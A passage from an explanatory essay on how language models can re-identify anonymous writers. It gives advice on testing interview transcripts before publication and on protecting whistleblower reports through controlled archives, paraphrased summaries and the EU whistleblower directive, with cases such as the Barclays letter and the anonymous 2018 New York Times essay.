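- Edit or remove the transcripts of anyone identified, then run all the attacks again.

The publisher should test every transcript, because a sample can miss rare cases. If agents identify nobody in a sample of 125, the true rate could still be about 2.4% by the rule of three, or 30 people in a set of 1,250. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent, testing all 1,250 would cost at most $5,000. The publisher should use a provider that doesn't keep the transcripts. It should also count the cases where an agent names the wrong person, since outsiders running the same attack might accuse the same innocent people.

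Passing a re-identification test shows only that the files withstood the models and public information available at the time. Sensitive interviews are therefore safer in a controlled archive, where researchers apply for access and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This slows research and excludes some people with good reasons to see the interviews, but the archive can tighten its rules as models improve, which a publisher can't do once the files are online.

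### Tip lines and whistleblowers

A whistleblower's report may pass from a hotline to a compliance officer, an investigator and finally the manager it accuses, and each of them could compare it with staff emails. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Piper about Glassdoor, where people review their employers. She expects companies to be able to paste in an anonymous review "and learn exactly who wrote it".

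Some executives do try to identify anonymous writers. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had hired. They failed, and British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. A bank with a language model and years of staff emails could do much of that search without involving anyone else, so there might be no witness to report it.

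European law already gives whistleblower hotlines a reason to protect the text of reports. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids hotlines to disclose who filed a report to anyone beyond authorised staff without that person's consent. The ban also covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the person's identity. This arguably includes the report's original wording if a model can recognise the writer from it.

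The safest practice is usually for one trusted person to read the report and pass on only the facts. Suppose a nurse writes, "I was gobsmacked to see him sign off yet another theatre list he hadn't so much as glanced at." The investigator needs to know only that a surgeon has repeatedly signed operating lists without reading them, so the summary can leave out her wording. If the hotline uses a model to write the summary, the model should run on the hotline's own computers.

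Newspapers face a similar choice. In 2018 the *New York Times* published an anonymous essay by an official in the Trump administration. Many readers suspected Vice President Mike Pence because the essay used the unusual word "lodestar", which he often used in speeches. The author was Miles Taylor, a Homeland Security official, who identified himself two years later. A summary of the facts would have avoided the mistaken suspicion of Pence, but it would also have lost much of the essay's force.

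Paraphrasing can also hinder an investigation. The person who summarises a report may misunderstand or soften it, and investigators sometimes judge credibility from the exact words. The hotline should therefore let the source correct the summary, and keep the original sealed in case an investigator or a court needs it.

A paraphrase also will not protect the nurse if only a few people saw the surgeon sign the lists. The hotline can ask her which details only she would know and leave them out. The investigator can then request the operating records of every surgeon in the hospital, so the inquiry looks like a routine audit.
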